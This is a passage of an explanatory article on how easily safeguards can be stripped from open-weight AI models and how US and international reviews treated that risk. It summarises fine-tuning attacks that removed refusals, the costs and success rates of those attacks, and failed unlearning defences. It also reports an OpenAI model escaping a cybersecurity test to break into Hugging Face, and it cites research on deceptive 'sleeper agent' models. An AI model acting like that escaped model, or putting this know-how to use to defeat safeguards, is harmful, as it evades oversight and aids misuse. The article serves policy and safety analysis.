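# Removability of model safeguards in government reviews of open-weight AI

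## Safeguards in open-weight models and the official reviews that examine them

In AI safety, removability means how easily someone who has a model's weights can disable its safeguards while keeping the model useful. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine a model's output. The safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop the model from giving harmful help, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and alter them, including to remove the safeguards. Since 2023, governments and international bodies have considered this problem several times, in documents of very different legal standing, while trying to decide whether open release needs separate rules.

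### What weights are and what downloading them allows

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long calculation, and its weights are the numbers used in that calculation. Developers set the weights through training, in which the model processes an enormous number of examples and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. Large language models have billions of weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and large enough computers can run the model.

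A closed model's weights stay on the developer's computers, and users send requests through a chatbot or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Most developers of such models keep back the training code and data, so the models are not open source, though people often call them that. Meta's Llama models, for example, come without training code and under a restrictive licence. This makes little difference to whether safeguards can be removed, because the weights are enough to do it.

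*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes the effects of releasing a model's weights. Outsiders can customise the model, run it on their own or rented machines without sending data to anyone, and use it without the developer seeing what they do. They usually customise it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small amount of new data. This takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. For example, a hospital can adapt a model to write medical notes while keeping patient records on site, and a small company can improve a model's performance in a language that the developer neglected.

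Users sometimes choose open-weight models because they lack the developer's restrictions. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code, Hall reported that September in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Seven of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

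### Safeguards inside the weights and around the model

Some safeguards are part of the weights. The most familiar is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests in general. A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data, for example to exclude texts on weapons-related biology, or try to remove that knowledge from a finished model through further training, which researchers call unlearning.

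Other safeguards are part of the service through which people use the model, and are separate from the model itself. Filters check requests and answers, and the company watches for patterns of abuse, may verify who its customers are, and can close accounts. In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared a Chinese model with American closed models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). To measure the American models' full capability, the institutes tested them without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. The developer of a closed model decides whether those safeguards are on, but anyone running an open-weight model can decide that for themselves.

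So developers cannot enforce the surrounding safeguards once they release a model's weights. They can publish a filter along with the weights, and in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) think this can be very valuable, but they also call such tools trivial to disable. A user can leave the filter off. Developers also cannot monitor or ban someone who runs the model at home, because that person has no account. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still filter and monitor its use, but only by its own customers.

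Open-weight models are downloaded with their built-in safeguards, so someone who runs a model unchanged will encounter the refusals its developer trained into it. But refusals are learned behaviour, stored in the model's weights like everything else it has learned, and further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so protection against tampering can at best make removing them sufficiently onerous. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* reported that the university's researchers, working with the non-profit FAR.AI, had defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested.

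Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, rank careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Undoing it means teaching the model something it never learned, which is harder than training away a refusal. Casper and colleagues find filtering more promising for whole scientific or engineering fields than for simple tendencies such as refusing. They leave open how well it can work where harmful and useful knowledge are closely entangled, as in hacking and defence against hacking.

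Safeguards can also weaken unintentionally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless data made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A hospital adapting a model for medical notes might therefore weaken its safeguards without noticing.

### Removal and jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. It does not change the weights, so the model still refuses the next person who makes the same request in plain words. The jailbreaker may also need a new trick once the old one stops working. Jailbreaks affect both closed and open models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) found that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. The developer of a closed model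 can respond by adding a filter, retraining the model or banning the user.

Removing a model's safeguards changes its weights. The altered model then answers harmful requests put in plain words, and no developer monitors its use. One person with the skill to remove the safeguards can publish the altered model, and people without that skill can download it. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

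Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, which can also remove safeguards. *AI Model Weights*, the background chapter of NTIA's 2024 report, cites research that removed protections from OpenAI's GPT-4 this way. With a closed model, though, the company keeps the altered model's weights and can inspect how customers use the fine-tuning service and shut off access.

### Why a release cannot be recalled

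Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which came to be downloaded more than three million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

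A hosting platform can take a model down, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Removal does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Some releases also do not go through a hosting platform. For example, the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party could control it.

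The largest models need data-centre hardware, which most users have to rent, and NTIA treated this as important in judging how well legal measures such as takedown requests could work. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. Even so, releasing a model of any size is irreversible, whereas a developer can open a closed model at any time. The safeguards in a released copy therefore stay as they were on the day of release, while the methods for removing them keep improving.

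### Marginal risk

The danger of releasing an open-weight model depends on what people could do without it. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model are equally good at finding flaws in software. The closed model refuses to help a criminal, and even if the criminal jailbreaks it, a filter may block the attempt or the provider may close the account. With the open-weight model, the criminal can remove the refusals and work without these restrictions. Marginal risk is the harm that open release adds to the harm the criminal could already do with the closed model, a search engine or ordinary hacking tools. It is smaller than the total harm the open-weight model could help cause, and it may be close to zero if the alternatives are just as useful.

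NTIA based its analysis on this idea, which it turned into a test with three conditions, and public commenters generally agreed with the approach. Under this comparison, removability matters more when the safeguards on closed models work better. If anyone could jailbreak the closed model in a few minutes, a criminal would gain little by removing the safeguards from the open-weight one.

A model with low marginal risk can still be unsafe. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues add that even if each release increases the risk only slightly, the total can grow large over time.

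### The official documents and their authority

President Biden asked for a report on the risks and benefits of widely available model weights, with policy recommendations, in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). NTIA consulted the public, received 332 comments and reported to him in July 2024. The report was advisory, so its recommendations did not bind companies, and agencies did not have to act on them unless the government chose to.

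The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a shared account of the scientific evidence, which they requested at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The writers had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so a government can accept everything in it and still regulate open weights heavily or not at all. The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a conference that Singapore's government organised, sets research priorities and describes itself as "not a policy document".

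Signing the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it meets its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that does not sign has to show compliance some other way. China's TC260, a national standards committee, issues guidance on how developers and open-source communities should share responsibility for preventing misuse.

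The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests particular models to measure what they can do and, in some assessments, how their safeguards perform. Publishing a result does not block a release. The current US arrangement for testing models before release is voluntary. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump ruled out reading the section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing.

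The main dates are these:

- October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the 30th. The Bletchley Park summit followed in November.
- February 2024: NTIA asked the public for comments on open weights.
- May 2024: The writers of the *International AI Safety Report* published an interim version.
- July 2024: NTIA released its report on the 30th.
- January 2025: Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on the 20th, a date given in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out the same month.
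- July 2025: The European Commission published the Code of Practice.
- November 2025: CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
- February 2026: The second *International AI Safety Report* appeared.
- June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the 2nd. It provides for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release.
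- July 2026: The UN panel issued its preliminary report, and the second Singapore Consensus came out. CAISI published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on the 8th and, with its British counterpart, the Kimi K3 results on the 23rd, four days before the date set for the release of that model's weights.
- August 2026: The White House completed its voluntary testing framework, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported on the 4th.
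- November 2026: Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It is not an official document, but it draws on the UN panel's report and TC260's guidance.

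## The studies behind the claim that safeguards are easily removed

NTIA and the writers of the *International AI Safety Report* relied on published experiments for what they wrote about removing safeguards. Most of these experiments were small and cheap. People tend to cite them together, as proof of one thing, but they bear on three separate questions:

- Can someone who has the weights get rid of the refusals?
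- Does the altered model still have abilities that could do serious harm?
- If the model never had such an ability, can someone train it in?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a weak model may agree to design a weapon and then produce nonsense. A model whose developer kept weapons biology out of the training data may comply with every request and still be of little use to an attacker, unless the attacker can teach it the missing biology.

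### Removing refusals from Llama models

In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 13B, one of the chat models Meta released in 2023. The computing cost them less than $200, the figure that NTIA later cited. Meta had spent far more on adding the safeguards, and had hired over 350 people for one stage of the safety training alone. The researchers estimated that the computing for the model's original training cost about $550,000, so an attacker could get a capable model without refusals for a tiny fraction of the cost of building one.

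The researchers compared the two versions on 520 harmful instructions from a public test set. Meta's version refused 99% of them, while the altered version refused 2%, or none when it had three attempts. Contractors also judged answers to another 783 prompts covering seven kinds of misuse, without knowing which model had written them. The altered model complied with 99.5% of the requests in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech. It scored about the same as Meta's version on eight general benchmarks, though slightly worse on most.

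This is good evidence that refusals are easy to remove without losing general ability, but weak evidence of danger, because the researchers did not test whether the harmful answers were correct. One evaluator rated the answers for helpfulness on a three-point scale. The public test set had little on biological weapons, and 24 of its 520 instructions were variations on how to build a bomb. Gade and colleagues expected the most harmful uses of Llama 2 to be things like scams, harassment and disinformation, and worried more about later models.

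Three of the same researchers, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), undid the safety training of the largest model in the family, Llama 2-Chat 70B, again for under $200 and on a single graphics chip. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* reported refusal rates of about 1% on two test sets, with performance intact on two general benchmarks.

The price of removing safeguards then fell sharply. For Meta's next model, Llama 3, *Badllama 3* (2024) reports a cost of under 50 cents for the 8B version and under $2.50 for the 70B version, where the work took 45 minutes. The same work had taken hundreds of hours of computing in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023. The result fits in a file of less than 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copies of the model to strip the safeguards.

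### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, tried to remove a model's safeguards without access to its weights. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training a model to refuse harmful requests.) They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service as part of a safety test they ran with the company. On 59 prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules, the share of harmful answers rose from 7% to 95%, while scores on five general benchmarks stayed close to the original model's. The researchers estimated the total cost at under $245, though they had to extrapolate the price of fine-tuning GPT-4 because OpenAI did not yet sell that service directly.

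The test was small, and the researchers labelled the answers themselves. The 7% figure probably overstates how often the original model answered harmful requests, since two of the four requests it answered were for tax advice and an article promoting gambling. On 16 harder requests, about topics such as theft and malware, the altered model answered ten immediately. It answered the other six in longer conversations, where the original GPT-4 still refused.

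Other researchers had found similar results with weaker models. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes tests by Qi and colleagues on Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closed model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. According to Gade and colleagues' summary of that work, training the smallest Llama 2-Chat model on ten examples was enough to draw harmful answers to half of the test prompts when the model had ten tries at each.

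Users can also remove a closed model's safeguards if the company sells fine-tuning, though the company keeps control of the service. After Zhan and colleagues reported their results, OpenAI began to block some harmful training prompts, but it did not block the researchers' own examples when they tried again.

### Early work on lasting safeguards

NTIA also cited early research on defences. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task is no easier than starting with an untrained one. They measured this by comparing the best scores an attacker can reach from the released model and from an untrained model, using the same examples. If the released model's score is no higher, it gives the attacker no head start.

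One study tested whether a developer could stop others from training a missing ability into a very small language model. As a stand-in for a harmful task, it used identifying people's gender from professional biographies with neutral pronouns. The simulated attacker could try 50 combinations of training settings. The protected model did about as badly at this task as an untrained one, but it could still identify people's professions. This was early evidence that such protection might be possible, but only for one narrow task on a model far too small to be dangerous. The method also requires the developer to know the harmful use in advance and to have data on it.

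Other researchers tried to remove knowledge from finished models. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced multiple-choice questions for measuring hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method for reducing it. The biology questions, which researchers have used widely since, cover knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. They are an imperfect measure. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

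A model that scores low after unlearning might also still have the knowledge and only have stopped giving the answer. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch et al., 2024) describes ways to check this, such as asking in another language or fine-tuning the model to see whether the knowledge comes back. Lynch and colleagues concluded that the field needed methods that remove knowledge more deeply.

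Later tests supported this. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) examines two unlearning methods, including the one from Li and colleagues, and reports that further training on harmless data restored the harmful capabilities. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Łucki and colleagues brought an unlearned model's score on the biology questions back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They did this without changing the model's weights, and concluded that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly hides knowledge.

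These results are more direct evidence about remaining ability than the Llama studies, because they measure hazardous knowledge and not just general performance. But the tests are multiple-choice, so the results fall far short of showing that someone could make a weapon.

### Modified models in circulation

People were sharing models without refusals by 2023, when Gade and colleagues found one on Hugging Face. Adam Hadley's 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, describes versions with the safeguards removed circulating on the same sites as the originals. People have removed safeguards from some large models within days of release, and researchers have demonstrated removal on Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights.

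Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, which tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, in a pilot benchmark and graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models were publicly downloadable versions with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across the whole sample, models fully refused 57% of the time and warned the user about the danger before answering another 15% of the time.

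The testers also tried to measure how useful the answers were. They ran web searches to see what a competent person could find in a similar time, and counted only help that went beyond this. About a third of the answers gave such help. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one such answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

These figures support both sides of the debate over open weights. The models stripped of their safeguards refused almost nothing, but many models with safeguards in place also helped. Changing the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Hadley did not find that closed models were consistently safer. The best results came from Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

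The pilot covered 26 of the 152 types of misuse on Tech Against Terrorism's list and included only two stripped models. Each test was a single question with no follow-up and no jailbreak, so Hadley treats the figures as a minimum. The stripped models' compliance rates measure only how often they agreed to help. Removing refusals can make a model perform worse, and Hadley wants future benchmarks to score willingness and usefulness separately, because a model can agree to help and answer badly.

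### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Hadley called on developers to try removing the safeguards from their own models before release and to publish the results. Hadley was not aware of any developer of a major open-weight model that had done so, but OpenAI had published such a test in August 2025. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported pre-release tests of hostile fine-tuning.

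In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b. They simulated an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had expertise, good training data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. They also used OpenAI's training tools, which few attackers would have.

Removing the model's refusals was the easy step. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, so the study is relevant to all three questions.

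The altered model's biology scores rose substantially, mostly because it no longer refused to answer and could browse the web. On one set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the researchers' baseline for human experts. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that task.

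The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. Scores on professional-level competition puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. The model solved none of the simulated network exercises without hints. It had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or dropping a promising approach too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set.

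The altered model performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. Other open-weight models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of releasing it to be small, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

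This result calls for caution, partly because OpenAI was assessing its own product. The researchers also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. They thought that better tools, or putting back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out, might make gpt-oss more capable.

Most importantly, the finding about hacking is about a model from August 2025. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack, according to Hadley, while the best American models reached step 28.5. A newer open-weight model may be much more useful to an attacker once its refusals are removed. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could reach the "High" level if progress continued.

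### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If removing a model's refusals leaves its knowledge intact, the obvious alternative is to stop the model from acquiring that knowledge. OpenAI had tried this with gpt-oss by filtering out hazardous biology data and roughly halving some of the other biology-related training data. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biological ability between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction.

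O'Brien and colleagues had more success. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on data with and without material related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on the biology questions and about as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material using scientific texts on the same subjects. The models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens (fragments of words). Safeguards that developers add after training had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated, harmless text did not restore the knowledge.

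This is the most direct evidence on whether training can give a model an ability it lacks. It shows that this can be much harder than removing refusals, but not that it is very hard. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training. Each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Casper and colleagues add that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

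Finding the right data may be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing. O'Brien and colleagues took the texts for their attacks from the WMDP project, which spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions. Truly dangerous material could be harder to collect. Nobody yet knows how the effort of collecting such data relates to how well a model learns from it.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. When the researchers gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the biology questions. Adding another safeguard after training helped, but every combination they tried failed when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The models were weaker than others of their size, and the tests were again multiple-choice.

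Defences that developers add after training still perform poorly. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, examined two meant to withstand hostile fine-tuning. The designers had assumed that an attacker needs fine-tuning to give the model a harmful ability. If the model already has that ability but refuses to use it, the attacker can skip fine-tuning and use other known ways to get past the refusals.

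Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in a survey published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026. They suspect that filtering failed for OpenAI and worked for O'Brien and colleagues because the two teams filtered differently. They cannot compare the two precisely, because developers often do not disclose how much data they filtered or how much computing they used to do it. Researchers have also tested resistance mainly against fine-tuning, although there are other ways to alter a model. Testing every kind of attack would take too much computing.

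## What the NTIA report of 2024 found about removing safeguards

NTIA took it as established that people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but it could not determine how much danger this adds. Its statements about removal rarely quantify the risk, and the sources behind them vary in quality.

### The mandate and the consultation

Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to hold a public consultation and then produce the report. The Secretary was to act through the head of NTIA and consult the Secretary of State.

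NTIA opened the consultation on 26 February 2024 with the Federal Register notice *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), with replies due by 27 March. Among other things, NTIA asked how the risks of public weights compare with those of closed ones, whether effective safeguards exist for weights that are already public, and what the prospects are for better ones. It also asked whether anyone can regain control of weights after release, at what cost and how reliably. NTIA warned in the notice that fine-tuning needs less and less computing power, which gives malicious users more opportunities.

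The agency received 332 comments and held two public events. Commenters disagreed about how much people can do with a model's weights. Anthony Barrett wrote that people can remove safeguards relatively easily from models with widely available weights, for instance by fine-tuning. Access Now, a digital rights group, warned that bad actors could remove built-in safety features and produce disinformation and abuse at scale. The Alliance for Trust in AI saw significant barriers to running and modifying large models, and thought it unclear whether the weights alone would greatly change what users can do.

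Both views can be right, because Barrett was writing about taking something away from a model, while the Alliance was writing about developing and modifying advanced AI in general, which is harder. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave an example of people adding something to a model. Less than a month after the release of Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, people had fine-tuned it on data about the shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability is "far from final" once the weights are public. The example shows how quickly people can extend a model, but not that this extension was dangerous.

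GitHub, the code-hosting company, argued that the evidence on marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. It also pointed out that most content posted online stays obscure unless a platform helps it spread, which is a reasonable caution against assuming that a modified model will reach many people.

NTIA did not count how many commenters held each view, and it made little use of these comments in its own discussion of removal. It quoted Barrett in a note to a sentence about how open weights help outsiders oversee AI, and Access Now in a note to a sentence about disinformation.

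### A definition that discounts safeguards

The executive order had already dealt with part of the problem in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. To meet the definition, a model must have all of these features:

- Its developer trained it on broad data. Such models generally use self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, a measure of size that for practical purposes means the number of weights.
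- It is useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or "could be easily modified" to do so.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception.

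Under a further clause, a model still meets the definition even if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards against dangerous use, so training it to refuse would not take it out of the category. Leaving out the dangerous ability might not be enough either, if someone else could easily add it.

The definition set out which models the government should examine, including closed ones. It was not a finding that safeguards fail. It doesn't limit how much money, skill or data an "easy" modification may take. Refusal training is a simple case because undoing it cost so little. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built in 2025 would be harder to classify because they resisted thousands of steps of retraining.

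The size threshold caused more trouble in practice because NTIA treated it as 10 billion parameters, which excluded many capable models from the report. NTIA acknowledged that size is a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, was too small to meet the definition but beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Evo, with about 7 billion parameters, was also too small.

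In the consultation, NTIA asked whether "widely available" should mean a particular level of distribution, such as 10,000 or a million recipients. It instead counted any open release of the weights to the public, by download or other means.

### The background chapter and its sources

In the report's background chapter, NTIA wrote that adversaries can remove an open model's safeguards through fine-tuning and then distribute the altered model freely, which limits the value of efforts to make the model safe.

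The experiments on Llama models support this statement, but NTIA did not cite them here. Its endnote for the statement, number 18, lists two other sources. One is a March 2023 story in *The Verge* about the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. The leak shows how weights spread, but it is little evidence of whether people can remove safeguards from them. The other is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to be deceptive and found that the deception persisted through safety training. This is almost the reverse problem, since it concerns bad behaviour that developers fail to train out. At most, the paper suggests that safety training may not repair a model after someone has tampered with it.

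The NTIA report gives only one price for removing safeguards, BadLlama's figure of under $200, which appears in endnote 33. NTIA used it to support the broader and more cautious claim that open weights could plausibly increase risks to public safety by letting more people use and extend what models can do.

In the background chapter, NTIA also acknowledges that users can get around some safeguards in closed models. It adds, without citing a source, that open-weight models have significantly fewer "model-based safeguards" overall. This is true of safeguards that are part of a service, but doubtful for refusals, because Llama 2-Chat refused almost every harmful instruction until the BadLlama researchers altered it.

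### Why protections for closed models do not carry over

The report discusses the removal of safeguards in most detail in *Public Safety*, its chapter on weapons and cyberattacks. NTIA judged that direct access to the weights makes safety features easier to bypass than in a closed model. Changes to the model may be hard for others to notice or control unless the person who made them uploads the altered model publicly.

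As examples of features that people can strip out, NTIA named three:

- content filters, which stop prohibited material from reaching the user
- blocklists of words, phrases and topics
- prompt shields, which are meant to stop prompts that try to get past the other measures

NTIA called these checks built-in safeguards, although developers usually add them around a model. BadLlama, which NTIA cited again here, is instead about refusals trained into the weights. The same note lists a 2005 article comparing the reliability and security of open-source and proprietary software, which is only distantly relevant to a claim about language models.

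NTIA said that providers of closed models can limit circumvention of safeguards by moderating the data users send to the model and by adding safety examples when a customer fine-tunes it. It found that these methods do not reliably work for open weights, citing a 2023 study by Seger and colleagues on the risks and benefits of open-sourcing highly capable models. Both methods require a provider that controls access to the model, and even then moderation can fail, as Zhan and colleagues found with GPT-4.

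Open weights can also make closed models less safe. People can experiment on an open model as much as they like, and some of the attacks they find work on other models. NTIA cited a jailbreak method for Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

NTIA had asked the public about the prospects for better safeguards but had little to report on them. It thought that developers might be able to weaken a model's ability to produce dangerous information before releasing it, and cited two early papers on unlearning. It admitted to "limited technical understanding" of how well different safeguards work relative to one another, and said the protections on closed models might turn out to add a lot. The later failures of unlearning justified this caution. NTIA also said that nobody can feasibly regain control of weights once they are released.

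The admission matters for the rest of the analysis, because estimating how much protection is lost by releasing a model's weights requires knowing how well a closed model's safeguards work.

### Bias and loss of control

NTIA also discussed the removal of safeguards in relation to discrimination. A developer may add guardrails against biased output, but users can later remove them by fine-tuning. The model could then be used, with little oversight, in a system that affects people's rights. NTIA gave no example of anyone removing guardrails to produce biased output, and called for more research on whether open models substantially change the risk.

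The freedom to modify a model also lets people make it safer. NTIA gave the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to create an online therapy chatbot and can add filters for harmful mental health content that the original developer may not have thought of.

NTIA discussed safeguard removal and loss of control in endnote 7, which explains the order's example of models that evade human oversight. It called this risk speculative, but thought open models raise particular concerns because people can remove "superficial safeguards" against misuse. They can also run the model with more permissions than its developer intended, or in different settings.

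NTIA did not pursue the subject because AI agents of the time could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. The article it quoted described agents that had succeeded in Minecraft but were mostly too unreliable for real use. This reason no longer holds, since an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in 2026. That model was closed and belonged to its developer, but with an open-weight model of similar ability, the user would decide what permissions it has.

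### The three conditions for a marginal risk

NTIA wanted to avoid restricting open models more tightly than other technology with similar risks and benefits. In the report, a risk therefore counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. The risk is greater from dual-use foundation models with widely available weights than from those without.
2. The risk is greater from dual-use foundation models than from other technology, such as search engines, or from AI models that do not meet the definition.
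3. The risk comes from models that will be released in future, over and above those whose weights are already public.

The condition about future models matters mainly for policies that restrict release, because such policies can do little about weights that people already have. NTIA did not apply each condition to removability separately, but readers can do so using its findings.

In the experiments that NTIA cited, removing safeguards cost no more than a few hundred dollars, whether the model was open-weight or closed. The two kinds of model differ more in what the provider can do afterwards. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

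NTIA also concluded from this case that adversaries might keep using closed models even when open ones are available, since the hackers had used closed models. Removability meets this condition in principle, because the provider cannot intervene once an open model's safeguards are removed, but NTIA could not say how much risk that adds. For weapons, NTIA found it unclear how jailbreaking future closed models would differ from modifying open ones, and how that difference would vary with the model's size, the type of system and the user's expertise.

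Comparing the risks of open and closed models also leaves out part of the problem. If people use open models to discover jailbreaks that work on closed ones, closed models become more dangerous too, so the difference in risk shrinks even though the total risk has grown.

Removing a model's safeguards adds marginal risk only if the altered model gives help that people could not get elsewhere, such as through a search engine. In July 2024, NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered any uplift (additional help) with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons over information on the internet. On that view, removing the refusals from a model of the time added no marginal risk from these weapons.

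A lot depends on that claim, but NTIA supported it poorly. The only note attached to it gives a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. NTIA cited a 2024 study by RAND, a research organisation, on AI and large-scale biological attacks for several nearby statements, but also warned that earlier evaluations might not cover all the available models.

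Releasing an open-weight model that is no more capable than an existing one adds little or no marginal risk. People will be able to remove its safeguards, but they can already get an equally capable model without safeguards. Removability matters a great deal if the new model has a dangerous ability that no earlier open model had, because its refusals may be the main thing keeping that ability from the public.

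This condition is hard to apply in advance. Most research covers released models, so it provides little evidence about future ones. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a model with the dangerous ability is released. Each released model also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one.

### What remained unclear, and the clearest finding of harm

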